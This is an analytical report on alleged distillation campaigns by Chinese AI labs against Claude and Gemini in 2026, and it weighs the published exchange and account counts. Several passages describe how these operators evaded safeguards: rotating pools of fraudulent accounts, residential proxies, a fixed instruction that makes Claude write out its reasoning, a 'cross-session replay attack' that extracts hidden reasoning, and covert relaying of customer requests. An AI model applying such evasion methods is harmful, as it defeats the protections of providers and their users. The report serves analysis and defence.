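Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, on 8 September 2026, the same day as the joint advisory. Another edition followed on 16 November, with an accompanying post, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The November edition focused on attacks that AI agents carry out largely by themselves.

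### The reported rush to Gemini 4

The newest claims about Gemini come from journalists' unnamed sources. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 26 November 2026 that Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the lab's work, and that the latest Google and Meta releases were attractive substitutes for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

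About a week later, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* gave a broader account, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter who said that Chinese developers were "rushing to extract capabilities" from the latest Gemini models. AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the story, *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), names the two models. It adds that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures, according to two people familiar with its internal discussions.

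The two stories support each other fairly well. Reuters had a source who knew Moonshot's side and The Information had sources who knew Google's, so they probably relied on different people. But all the sources are anonymous, and neither story gives a count of prompts, accounts or bans. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) notes that The Information's report identified no companies and that Google had not commented publicly. The claim that Gemini is now the "hottest" target is especially hard to check because providers do not publish comparable figures.

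According to Faisal, DeepMind noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for Gemini 4, with query patterns that closely matched distillation by Chinese companies. If so, it detected this activity partly from overall volume, whereas the February case study focuses on the content of the prompts. Volume is hard to interpret just after a launch, when legitimate demand also jumps. Google, like OpenAI, lawfully serves some Chinese-owned customers, so heavy use by one of them doesn't necessarily break any rule.

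The crackdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic may have pushed distillers towards Google, but a strong new model would have attracted them anyway, and Reuters' source mentioned both reasons. Google is now reportedly banning accounts, whereas in February it emphasised defences that work on the model's output. But its own investigators warned in May that automated sign-ups make bans easy to get around, and the plans for further measures suggest that DeepMind does not expect bans to be enough.

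## Anthropic's February 2026 report on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In a post on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Neither OpenAI nor Google had published both names and numbers. Anthropic did not define an exchange, but it is apparently one request and the model's response. Anthropic's website marks the post as modified on 9 September 2026, but SCSP printed the same counts for the three companies in October, so the change probably did not affect them.

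The totals average about 690 exchanges per account. Anthropic gave no start or end dates, so the daily rate is unknown. A programmer using a coding agent, software that calls the model repeatedly to finish a task, could reach 690 within days.

### DeepSeek

Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about 1 per cent of the total. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. A student model can train on these plausible reconstructions in the same way as on Claude's original reasoning traces. Other prompts had Claude score answers against a list of marking criteria, making it the judge in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used Claude to produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the aim was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models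 to steer conversations away from such topics.

Anthropic saw identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across the accounts. It interpreted these as load balancing, which spreads requests over many accounts to get more through, keep the service reliable and avoid detection. The shared payment methods are probably the strongest sign of a common operator, because unrelated customers seldom pay with the same card. But all of these signs would also fit a reseller operating the accounts. To link the accounts to DeepSeek, Anthropic relied on request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. It said the metadata led to specific researchers at the company, but did not say what the metadata contained.

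In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert guessed that a small team had done this without much of DeepSeek's training organisation knowing. He thinks Anthropic put DeepSeek first in its post because it is the Chinese AI company Americans know best.

### Moonshot

Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million exchanges, which covered coding, data analysis, computer vision, software tool use, and agents that operate a computer as a person would.

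This campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used different types of account and several routes to the model. Anthropic did not list the types, but it said fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations. A university account and a startup account would normally behave differently, so a provider has less reason to compare them.

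Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the average for all three campaigns. Individual accounts were therefore fairly conspicuous, and the connection between them was hidden mainly by their variety.

Anthropic named Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. If the match is right, their seniority makes it less likely that a few engineers were acting on their own.

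In a later phase, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic did not say whether Moonshot succeeded, and outside experts disagree about how often such attempts work. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, saw no evidence that distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning. Lambert, in the later post *How distillation is used today*, writes that labs make their fine-tuning data by getting reasoning out of the API.

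### MiniMax

MiniMax was the largest user, with more than 13 million exchanges, nearly four-fifths of the total. It concentrated on agentic coding and on tool use and orchestration (getting a model to choose, call and coordinate other software).

When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest developers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch is weak evidence of distillation. It is better evidence that the accounts were connected, since thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch at the same time and in the same way.

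Anthropic attributed the campaign to MiniMax using request metadata and infrastructure indicators, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and said this let it observe the whole process from data generation to launch. Anthropic did not say when it cut off the accounts, so the 13 million exchanges may include some that took place after detection.

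### The network of 20,000 accounts

Anthropic calls the proxy services' networks of fraudulent accounts "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests.

Anthropic did not say which of the three companies used this network, or whether the headline figure of 24,000 accounts includes all 20,000 of the network's accounts. If it does, most of the 24,000 came from a single reseller and also carried requests from people who wanted help with their homework or code. The figure of 16 million would then depend on how well Anthropic separated those requests from distillation. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, carefully described the 16 million as interactions that Anthropic "judged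 to be distillation attempts" in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026).

CNAS thinks the similar methods of the three campaigns suggest "sustained, possibly coordinated efforts". A simpler explanation is that the companies bought access from the same resellers, or from resellers running the same software.

### One prompt and thousands of variants

Anthropic published an example that approximates prompts it had seen many times. In it, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, with the reasoning fully laid out. An analyst at a supermarket chain might write a similar prompt before pasting in a month's sales, and would sensibly ask for the reasoning in order to check the work.

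Suppose instead that 300 accounts, registered to customers with no apparent connection, send 30,000 versions of this prompt in which only the subject changes. Each account sends only 100, no more than a busy analyst might. But 300 unrelated customers would word their requests differently, ask about other things too, and follow up when an answer was unhelpful. The prompts are much more likely to come from one operator filling in a template.

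Anthropic looks for a high volume of prompts in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training a model. A legitimate app that adds one template to every customer's question can show all of these signs, but its developer would normally send the prompts from a single account and have no reason to spread them over 300 fake ones. Coordination between accounts is therefore at least as important a sign as repetition, and a provider that examines accounts one at a time will miss it. Content is a weaker sign, because coding is valuable for training and is also one of the main things people pay to use Claude for.

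### Testing the size claims

Anthropic published no token count. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The estimate leaves out DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges Lambert thought would have a "negligible" effect on its next model.

CNAS applied the same range to all three companies, which hardly changes the total. But it then claimed that the tokens, even divided among the three, would exceed the 6.4 billion in the supervised fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 "by orders of magnitude". Applying Lambert's assumption to each company separately gives a different result.

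| Company | Exchanges (at least) | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 |
| All three | 16.55 million | 166 to 414 billion | 26 to 65 |

CNAS's claim is wrong for DeepSeek, whose disclosed share is smaller than R1's dataset, and exaggerated for the other two. "Orders of magnitude" implies at least a hundredfold difference, and even the three companies combined do not reach that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a smaller benchmark, the 800,000 examples (about 4 billion tokens) used to distil R1 into other models. DeepSeek's share is smaller than that too. Comparing examples instead of tokens avoids Lambert's assumption, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges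 are less than a fifth of 800,000.

The table is based on the assumption that exchanges were equally long, on average, at all three companies. They probably weren't, since a grade can be a few words and a coding session can run to many pages. But DeepSeek's exchanges would have had to average about 43,000 tokens to match R1's dataset, and about 4.3 million, or roughly 30 novels, to total 100 times as much.

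MiniMax's total may count the same text many times, because a coding agent typically sends the whole conversation again at every step. If Anthropic counted each step as an exchange, a 30-step task would count as 30 exchanges, and 13 million exchanges would represent about 430,000 tasks of that length. This would still be a large training set, but it would contain far fewer distinct tokens than the table suggests.

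Lambert nevertheless thinks the combined amount is enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into a capable assistant. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be quite reasonable. But a lab would not train on everything it collected. Much distillation uses many tokens to clean existing data and keeps only a few good ones. Researchers have also often found that a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make the student model worse.

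The true volume could also be much higher, because Anthropic counted only what it detected on its own model. SCSP treats the counts as lower bounds and as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The day after the post, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the three companies. A lawsuit would have been one way to test the figures.

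### How much distillation explains Chinese models' progress

Anthropic wrote that these labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic has a policy interest in this conclusion because it supports US export controls on advanced chips. It argues that people who don't know about distillation mistake Chinese progress for proof that the controls have failed.

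The US government seems to go further. An official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, which show that distillation is common and often quite open, but not how much of China's progress it explains. In one published project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model.

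The main technical objection is that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, not from imitating a teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes this case and calls the effect of distillation "oversold". The teacher's answers mostly help a student get started. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries, a thousand attempts will usually produce no success to reward, so the model learns nothing. If some worked solutions from Claude raise its success rate to one in 20, the same thousand attempts will produce about 50 successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

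A lab can get started without a teacher model. The Zyphra developer points out that the original R1 paper describes a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, which worked but was less efficient. A lab can also have its model attempt each problem many times and fine-tune it on the best attempts, which again takes more computing power. The need for more computing power partly undermines the objection, because Chinese labs are short of it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese lab, Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, and says getting into a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

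CNAS argues that a better starting model gives an advantage that grows, because a model that can solve more problems at the outset learns from harder ones during reinforcement learning, and developers can then train the next model on its improved outputs. Critics accept that the starting point matters but think the later work matters much more. The Zyphra developer says the real bottlenecks are building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably.

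But campaigns may also help with these bottlenecks. Anthropic said that some labs use Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used it as a grader. Lambert replies in *How distillation is used today* that there were very few grading samples, probably enough for a small experiment or to set up an internal grading model, and that using the strongest models as judges throughout training would cost too much. His reply is good on grading but does not address the generated tasks, for which Anthropic gave no separate count.

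Sokhansanj questions whether distillation is decisive, since DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet its models are among China's most powerful. If distillation were decisive, one might expect the lab that used Claude most to lead. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts only exchanges with Claude, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models too. It also counts only the exchanges Anthropic found, so a lab that hid its traffic better would appear to have distilled less.

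CNAS's best-known reply to the sceptics is that these are capable firms in a cutthroat market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to run such campaigns if they were not worthwhile. This shows that the companies expected some benefit, but not that the benefit was large. A lab might sensibly buy cheap data even if it made its model only slightly better. The Zyphra developer says that labs, including Zyphra, prefer to get data from models rather than human experts mainly because it costs less.

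CNAS also points out that China has few equivalents of Scale AI, an American company that supplies AI developers with work by paid experts, which suggests that Chinese labs depend on distillation instead. The Zyphra developer answers that China has plenty of experts and could build such an industry quickly if it had to. If both are right, losing access to Claude would hurt Chinese labs at first but matter less over time.

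Epoch AI has made the most useful estimate of distillation's benefit, by studying smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family that were distilled from DeepSeek's R1. On a mathematics test, distillation helped as much as increasing pre-training compute by multiple orders of magnitude, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it helped only as much as a several-fold increase. The student's size also mattered. R1 scored 72 per cent on GPQA, compared with 62 per cent for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 34 per cent for one with 1.5 billion. From a wider range of evidence, which it admits is patchy, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold but cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

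The timing of Chinese progress does not fit neatly with the idea that distillation is its main cause. SCSP charts the gap between the best US and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. It then grew to 9 by November 2025, although Google reported that distillation attacks increased over that period. The gap may have grown because American labs sped up, and SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

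Lambert thinks distillation is having less effect as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and sometimes a smaller, unexpected one works better. MiniMax's behaviour partly fits this, since it kept just over half of its traffic on the models it was already using when the new Claude came out, though price could also explain that.

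A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS concedes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Toner concluded in April that public information does not show how large a role distillation plays, but that it is unlikely to be the primary factor. This still looks like the best reading of the evidence. Distillation probably saves Chinese labs time and a good deal of computing power, but they must still do most of the difficult work themselves.

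Distillation could be worth stopping even if it is a secondary cause. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list distillation, smuggled chips and espionage among several ways Chinese labs benefit from American ones. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant relative to the effort needed to stop it. The investor Kevin Xu, cited by Interconnects, thinks a crackdown could backfire. He argues that Chinese labs that rely on distillation to stay close to the frontier may never learn the techniques needed to take the lead, and that cutting them off would force them to learn.

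## The Alibaba campaign as Anthropic described it in June and in September 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology group that makes the Qwen models, had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. In its September threat report, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at over 151 million. The two counts cover different but overlapping periods, and Anthropic did not explain in the report how they relate. Either the campaign grew greatly after Anthropic found it, or Anthropic at first counted only part of it, or both.

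### The letter of 10 June

Anthropic addressed the letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, shortly before a hearing on AI. The letter doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders depend on journalists who saw it. The Reuters story *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The Bloomberg story *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models* (Eastland) adds that White House officials also received the letter.

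The Alibaba campaign involved about 1.7 times as many exchanges as the February campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined, from nearly the same number of accounts. The average account therefore made about 1,150 exchanges, compared with 690 in February.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic called the Alibaba campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* went beyond that claim in its opening sentence, calling the campaign the largest yet against any US AI company. Anthropic can count only the traffic to its own models, and OpenAI has published no count for comparison.

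Anthropic also told the senators that Alibaba had acted in defiance of the White House, which published a memo on distillation on 23 April. The letter's count of exchanges starts the day before the memo, though nearly all of them came after it. The joint advisory of September 2026 dates Alibaba's distillation of Claude to late 2025, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If that is right, Alibaba continued an existing campaign after the memo rather than starting a new one, which is still defiant but less "brazen", the word Anthropic used.

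*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in the letter that distillation turns "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. Anthropic also warns that distillation will help Chinese companies sooner match the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview, a Claude model that it does not offer to the general public. The warning about cyber capabilities is a forecast about what labs can build from weaker models. In September, Anthropic said it had not observed any distillation attempts against Mythos Preview itself.

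Anthropic asked the government for clearer antitrust guidelines, so that American companies could share more information about distillation, as well as continued export controls on advanced chips and penalties for firms that distil without permission. Such penalties are more practical against Alibaba than against a start-up such as DeepSeek. Anthropic pointed out that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and operates in the United States, which gives American regulators leverage over it. Uren agrees that action against specific companies looks more promising than dismantling the reseller market, but doubts that the US government would risk its trade relationship with China. Alibaba had no comment when Bloomberg asked about the letter.

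### What Alibaba collected

The September report gives much more detail on how the campaign worked. The campaign mainly targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible response before giving the final answer. Alibaba then saved the responses and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning.

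The requests covered software engineering, agentic tasks, long-horizon tasks (jobs that take a model many steps to finish) and kernel development. "Kernel" here probably means a low-level program that runs calculations on AI chips. Better kernels get more work out of the same chip, so skill at writing them would be especially useful to a company that cannot freely buy the best American hardware.

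Anthropic says the transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but did not say how many went into each model or how much each improved. The claim suggests that Alibaba collected data for longer than the three months in the September count, because a lab must gather data before training on it, and three successive versions would be a lot to train and release between May and July. The advisory's date of late 2025 also suggests an earlier start. Anthropic did not name Alibaba in its February post, so it had either not yet noticed this earlier activity, not yet tied it to Alibaba, or decided not to disclose it.

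A provider's logs don't show how a customer later used the answers, so Anthropic may have learned about the training from another part of Alibaba's traffic. It reported that Alibaba also used Claude for its own AI research and development, to build internal infrastructure for developing models, create reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with a way of scoring the result) and work on model architecture. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a training script usually has to show it the script. Anthropic did not say this was its source, but such requests would explain how the company could name particular Qwen versions.

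In this research use, Alibaba wanted working code or advice rather than examples for a student model to imitate, so it isn't distillation. The research use may have helped Qwen just as much as distillation. It is also harder to spot from the prompts, because an engineer debugging a data pipeline at Alibaba asks much the same questions as one at a bank.

Some Alibaba employees apparently used Claude openly before the company restricted it. The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Alibaba would bar employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at work from 10 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code*, security researchers had alleged that the tool contained hidden code for detecting users in China or at Chinese AI labs. The ban fell within the period of the September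 count and may have reduced everyday engineering use in the last three weeks of July, but an automated collection system could send its requests without Claude Code.

Anthropic says Alibaba's "distillation attacks" involved 151 million exchanges, but doesn't say whether that count leaves out the research use. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert assumed for the February campaigns, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. Alibaba can hardly have wanted that much for fine-tuning. As with MiniMax, long agentic tasks probably inflate the count. At 30 exchanges per task, 151 million exchanges would be about 5 million tasks.

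### The move to a second pool of accounts

Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts. Their operators used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections so it seems to come from an ordinary household. When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba "quickly shifted" its traffic to the second.

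The speed of the move suggests that the second pool already existed, or that a reseller could supply one at short notice. Either is plausible in the market Uren describes, where some businesses specialise in registering accounts in bulk and others in providing foreign phone numbers or payment. A lab that loses its accounts can buy replacements from these businesses, which have enough other customers to keep operating without it.

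Anthropic's policy of attributing accounts before banning them evidently did not let it shut down Alibaba's whole operation on the first attempt. It may not have known about the second pool of accounts, or it may have known about them without realising Alibaba could use them. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, so the pool would not have looked like it belonged to one company.

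The fixed instruction probably let Anthropic see the move, because the same text would have appeared in requests from the new accounts. It could also have helped Anthropic separate Alibaba's requests from those of the pool's other users. However, Anthropic did not describe its method, and Alibaba's research requests may not have included the instruction.

Anthropic did not say when it imposed the ban, how large the second pool was, how much traffic moved, or whether it had closed the second pool by the end of July. Without the date of the ban, outsiders cannot tell whether the move happened before or after the letter to the senators.

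### The missing 122 million exchanges

| | Letter of 10 June | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | May to July (92 days, if it means all three months) |
| Exchanges | More than 28.8 million | Over 151 million |
| Average per day | 0.64 million | 1.64 million |
| Busiest day | Not reported | Nearly 3 million |
| Accounts | Almost 25,000 | More than 3,500 at the peak; nearly 5,000 in the first pool; no figure for the second |

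The two periods overlap by 36 days, from 1 May to 5 June. At least 122 million of the exchanges in the September total were not counted in the June letter, even if all of the letter's exchanges fell within those 36 days. The number is probably nearer 128 million, because the letter also covers nine days in April that the September report does not.

If all of the additional traffic came after 5 June, Alibaba sent about 2.2 million exchanges a day for the remaining eight weeks, more than three times the rate in the letter. Anthropic's detection would then look good, since by June it had found essentially all the traffic up to that point and tied it to the right company, but its enforcement would look poor, because the campaign more than tripled after Anthropic knew who was behind it.

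The other possibility is that Anthropic went back and found traffic from May and early June that it had missed. If Alibaba sent 1.64 million exchanges a day throughout, it would have sent 59 million by 5 June, of which Anthropic counted at most 28.8 million in its letter. Anthropic's recall in June would then have been below 50 per cent, measured against the traffic it later found, and lower still if there was traffic it never found.

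This second explanation has a limit, because Alibaba never exceeded 3 million exchanges a day. It cannot have sent more than 108 million in the 36 days up to 5 June, so at least 43 million must have come afterwards, or about 0.77 million a day. The table shows the two extremes and the steady rate between them, and assumes that all 28.8 million exchanges fell in May and June, which is the reading most favourable to the letter.

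| When the traffic came | 1 May to 5 June | 6 June to 31 July | Daily rate after 5 June | Share of the earlier traffic in the June count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As late as possible | 28.8 million | 122 million | 2.2 million | All |
| At a steady rate | 59 million | 92 million | 1.6 million | 49 per cent at most |
| As early as possible | 108 million | 43 million | 0.8 million | 27 per cent at most |

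Anthropic's detection looks worst, and its enforcement best, if Alibaba was already sending 3 million exchanges a day in May. Anthropic would then have missed nearly three-quarters of them at the time, but the traffic would have fallen by about three-quarters afterwards. If the June count was complete, Anthropic missed nothing, but the traffic then more than tripled. In every case the campaign continued after 5 June, at a daily rate at least as high as the one Anthropic had reported to the senators.

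The increase probably reflects both later activity and an upward revision of the earlier count. If it all came from later activity, Alibaba would have had to average nearly three-quarters of the volume of its record day for eight weeks, which is possible but demanding. An upward revision is also likely because Anthropic dated the letter only five days after the end of its count, which left little time to trace accounts not yet connected with Alibaba. Once investigators knew the fixed instruction, they could have searched for it in whatever older logs Anthropic still held. However, Alibaba had a second pool ready and an obvious use for more data, and nothing in the September report suggests that it was slowing down.

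"Missed" can also mean two things. Anthropic may not have recognised some of the May traffic as distillation, or it may have recognised it, and even blocked some of the accounts, without yet being able to tell whose they were. The second would be only a failure of attribution, which is much less worrying for a company whose aim is to stop the requests.

Anthropic may also have counted different things in June and September. If the June figure covered only requests with the fixed instruction and the September figure covered everything Alibaba sent, part of the increase would reflect a wider definition. Anthropic must have daily figures, since it published the daily peak. Separate totals for May, June and July would resolve most of the uncertainty.

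### Why the account numbers do not match

The account figures for June (almost 25,000) and September (3,500 or 5,000) measure different things, so they don't show that the number of accounts fell while traffic rose. The June figure, from the letter, is a total over six weeks, whereas the 3,500 seems to be the number of accounts active when traffic peaked.

Those two could both be right if the accounts were short-lived. At the peak, each account sent up to about 850 exchanges a day. At that rate, 750 accounts would have been enough to reach the letter's daily average of 0.64 million exchanges, and Alibaba would have used 25,000 accounts in 45 days only by replacing each one after little more than a day. Such rapid turnover is conceivable. Uren notes that transfer stations keep their prices low partly by using the free credits that come with new accounts. Such an account loses much of its value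 once the credit is gone. But the accounts may equally have lasted for weeks and sent far fewer exchanges a day.

The first pool is harder to reconcile with the 25,000 accounts in the letter. If it contained nearly 5,000 accounts in total, at least 20,000 must have been somewhere else. They could have belonged to the second pool, or to smaller groups that Anthropic did not count among the two "main" ones. The 5,000 may instead be the number open at any one time, with new accounts constantly replacing closed ones. Anthropic may also have decided over the summer that some of the 25,000 belonged to other customers of the same resellers. Each explanation is reasonable, and the published figures do not support one over the others.

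Even an exact count of accounts would be a poor measure of the campaign. Resellers split one expensive subscription among several customers, according to Uren, so a single account can carry many people's requests. A lab can also go through thousands of accounts. When DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba all send requests through one account, Anthropic could reasonably count it once for the reseller or three times, once for each company.

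## Six more companies in Anthropic's September 2026 report

In its threat report of 10 September 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic accused six Chinese companies besides Alibaba of distillation: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says the six obtained their data in different ways. It published exchange counts for only four of them, over periods ranging from 14 days to three months, so the table adds daily averages.

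| Company | Exchanges (at least) | Period | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 5,380, for one ten-day episode |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 273, for ten days of collecting reasoning |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |
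| SenseTime | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown | Not stated |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown | Not stated |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic did not explain why it chose such different periods. DeepSeek's 14 days may be the whole campaign, its busiest stretch, or the only stretch investigators analysed. If they were the busiest, the comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's activity, because Moonshot's average includes any quiet weeks. The same problem affects the total in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), which adds up all the published company counts to get roughly 190 million exchanges, four-fifths of them Alibaba's.

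Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", but its September report mostly leaves out how it connected the accounts to the companies. In February, it had mentioned metadata that matched particular employees.

### Claude's answers under Kimi's name

According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus, a line of powerful Claude models. Most of the accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models.

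Stan wrote that all seven companies had relayed customers' requests, but Anthropic describes live relaying only by Moonshot and DeepSeek.

The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) distinguishes this practice from distillation in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. A distilled model can answer on its own after training, while a service that relays requests needs Claude for each one. Claude may therefore have written the answers that impressed Kimi's customers. Outsiders can test a model whose weights are public, but only a company's own records can show which model answered a question on its website. 林 adds that the extent of Moonshot's reliance on Claude depends partly on the share of requests it relayed, which Anthropic did not give and probably could not know.

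Relayed requests lack many of the usual signs of distillation. Real people wrote them about whatever they needed help with, so they share no template and include many follow-up questions. Moonshot also spread them across 5,380 accounts, which averaged about 56 requests each over the ten days, or fewer than six a day. Its accounts in the February report averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. An account with so few requests looks like it belongs to a light user, though it might still be detectable if the requests came from different people writing about unrelated things.

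The relay handled about 30,000 requests a day, an eighth of Moonshot's average from May to July. Unless those ten days were unusually quiet, most of the 23 million exchanges probably didn't go through it. Anthropic says only that Moonshot also extracted reasoning it had "harvested through other means".

Anthropic did not explain how it knew that Moonshot's customers received Claude's replies, given that it could not see their screens. It could have inferred this from follow-up messages. For example, a complaint that Claude's suggested fix for a program had failed would show that somebody had read the suggestion.

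It is also unclear whether Moonshot distilled Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. In July the US government accused Moonshot of covertly copying an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that US agencies allege Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3. Anthropic's account of Moonshot does not mention Fable. Anthropic says one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, but the only company it connects with Fable is Zhipu. That case may be Moonshot's, if Anthropic did not count Zhipu's attempt because it failed. Alternatively, Anthropic may not share the government's view.

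### DeepSeek's eightyfold increase

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also relayed customers' requests, but more selectively. It tagged people who were using its models through a coding harness, software that gives a model access to files and tools so that it can work on a program, and sent requests from some of them to Opus. Harnesses include OpenCode and Anthropic's own Claude Code, which some programmers connect to other companies' models.

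Anthropic did not say why DeepSeek wanted these users. Coding sessions make good training data because they contain long, realistic tasks, and the results often show whether the code worked. They would also have been hard to spot, because a Claude Code session routed through DeepSeek should look much like one that comes directly from a programmer.

DeepSeek and Moonshot obtained reasoning traces that Claude would normally have summarised. They abused a mechanism that lets Claude use its earlier reasoning later in a conversation. Anthropic calls this technique a "cross-session replay attack". Sokhansanj had seen no evidence that distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning. If Anthropic is right, these two companies did, though Anthropic did not say how many of their exchanges yielded a full trace.

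Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days, about 80 times the 150,000 it reported in February. It did not say how long the earlier campaign lasted, so outsiders cannot compare the daily rates. If the earlier campaign lasted a month, the daily rate rose about 170-fold.

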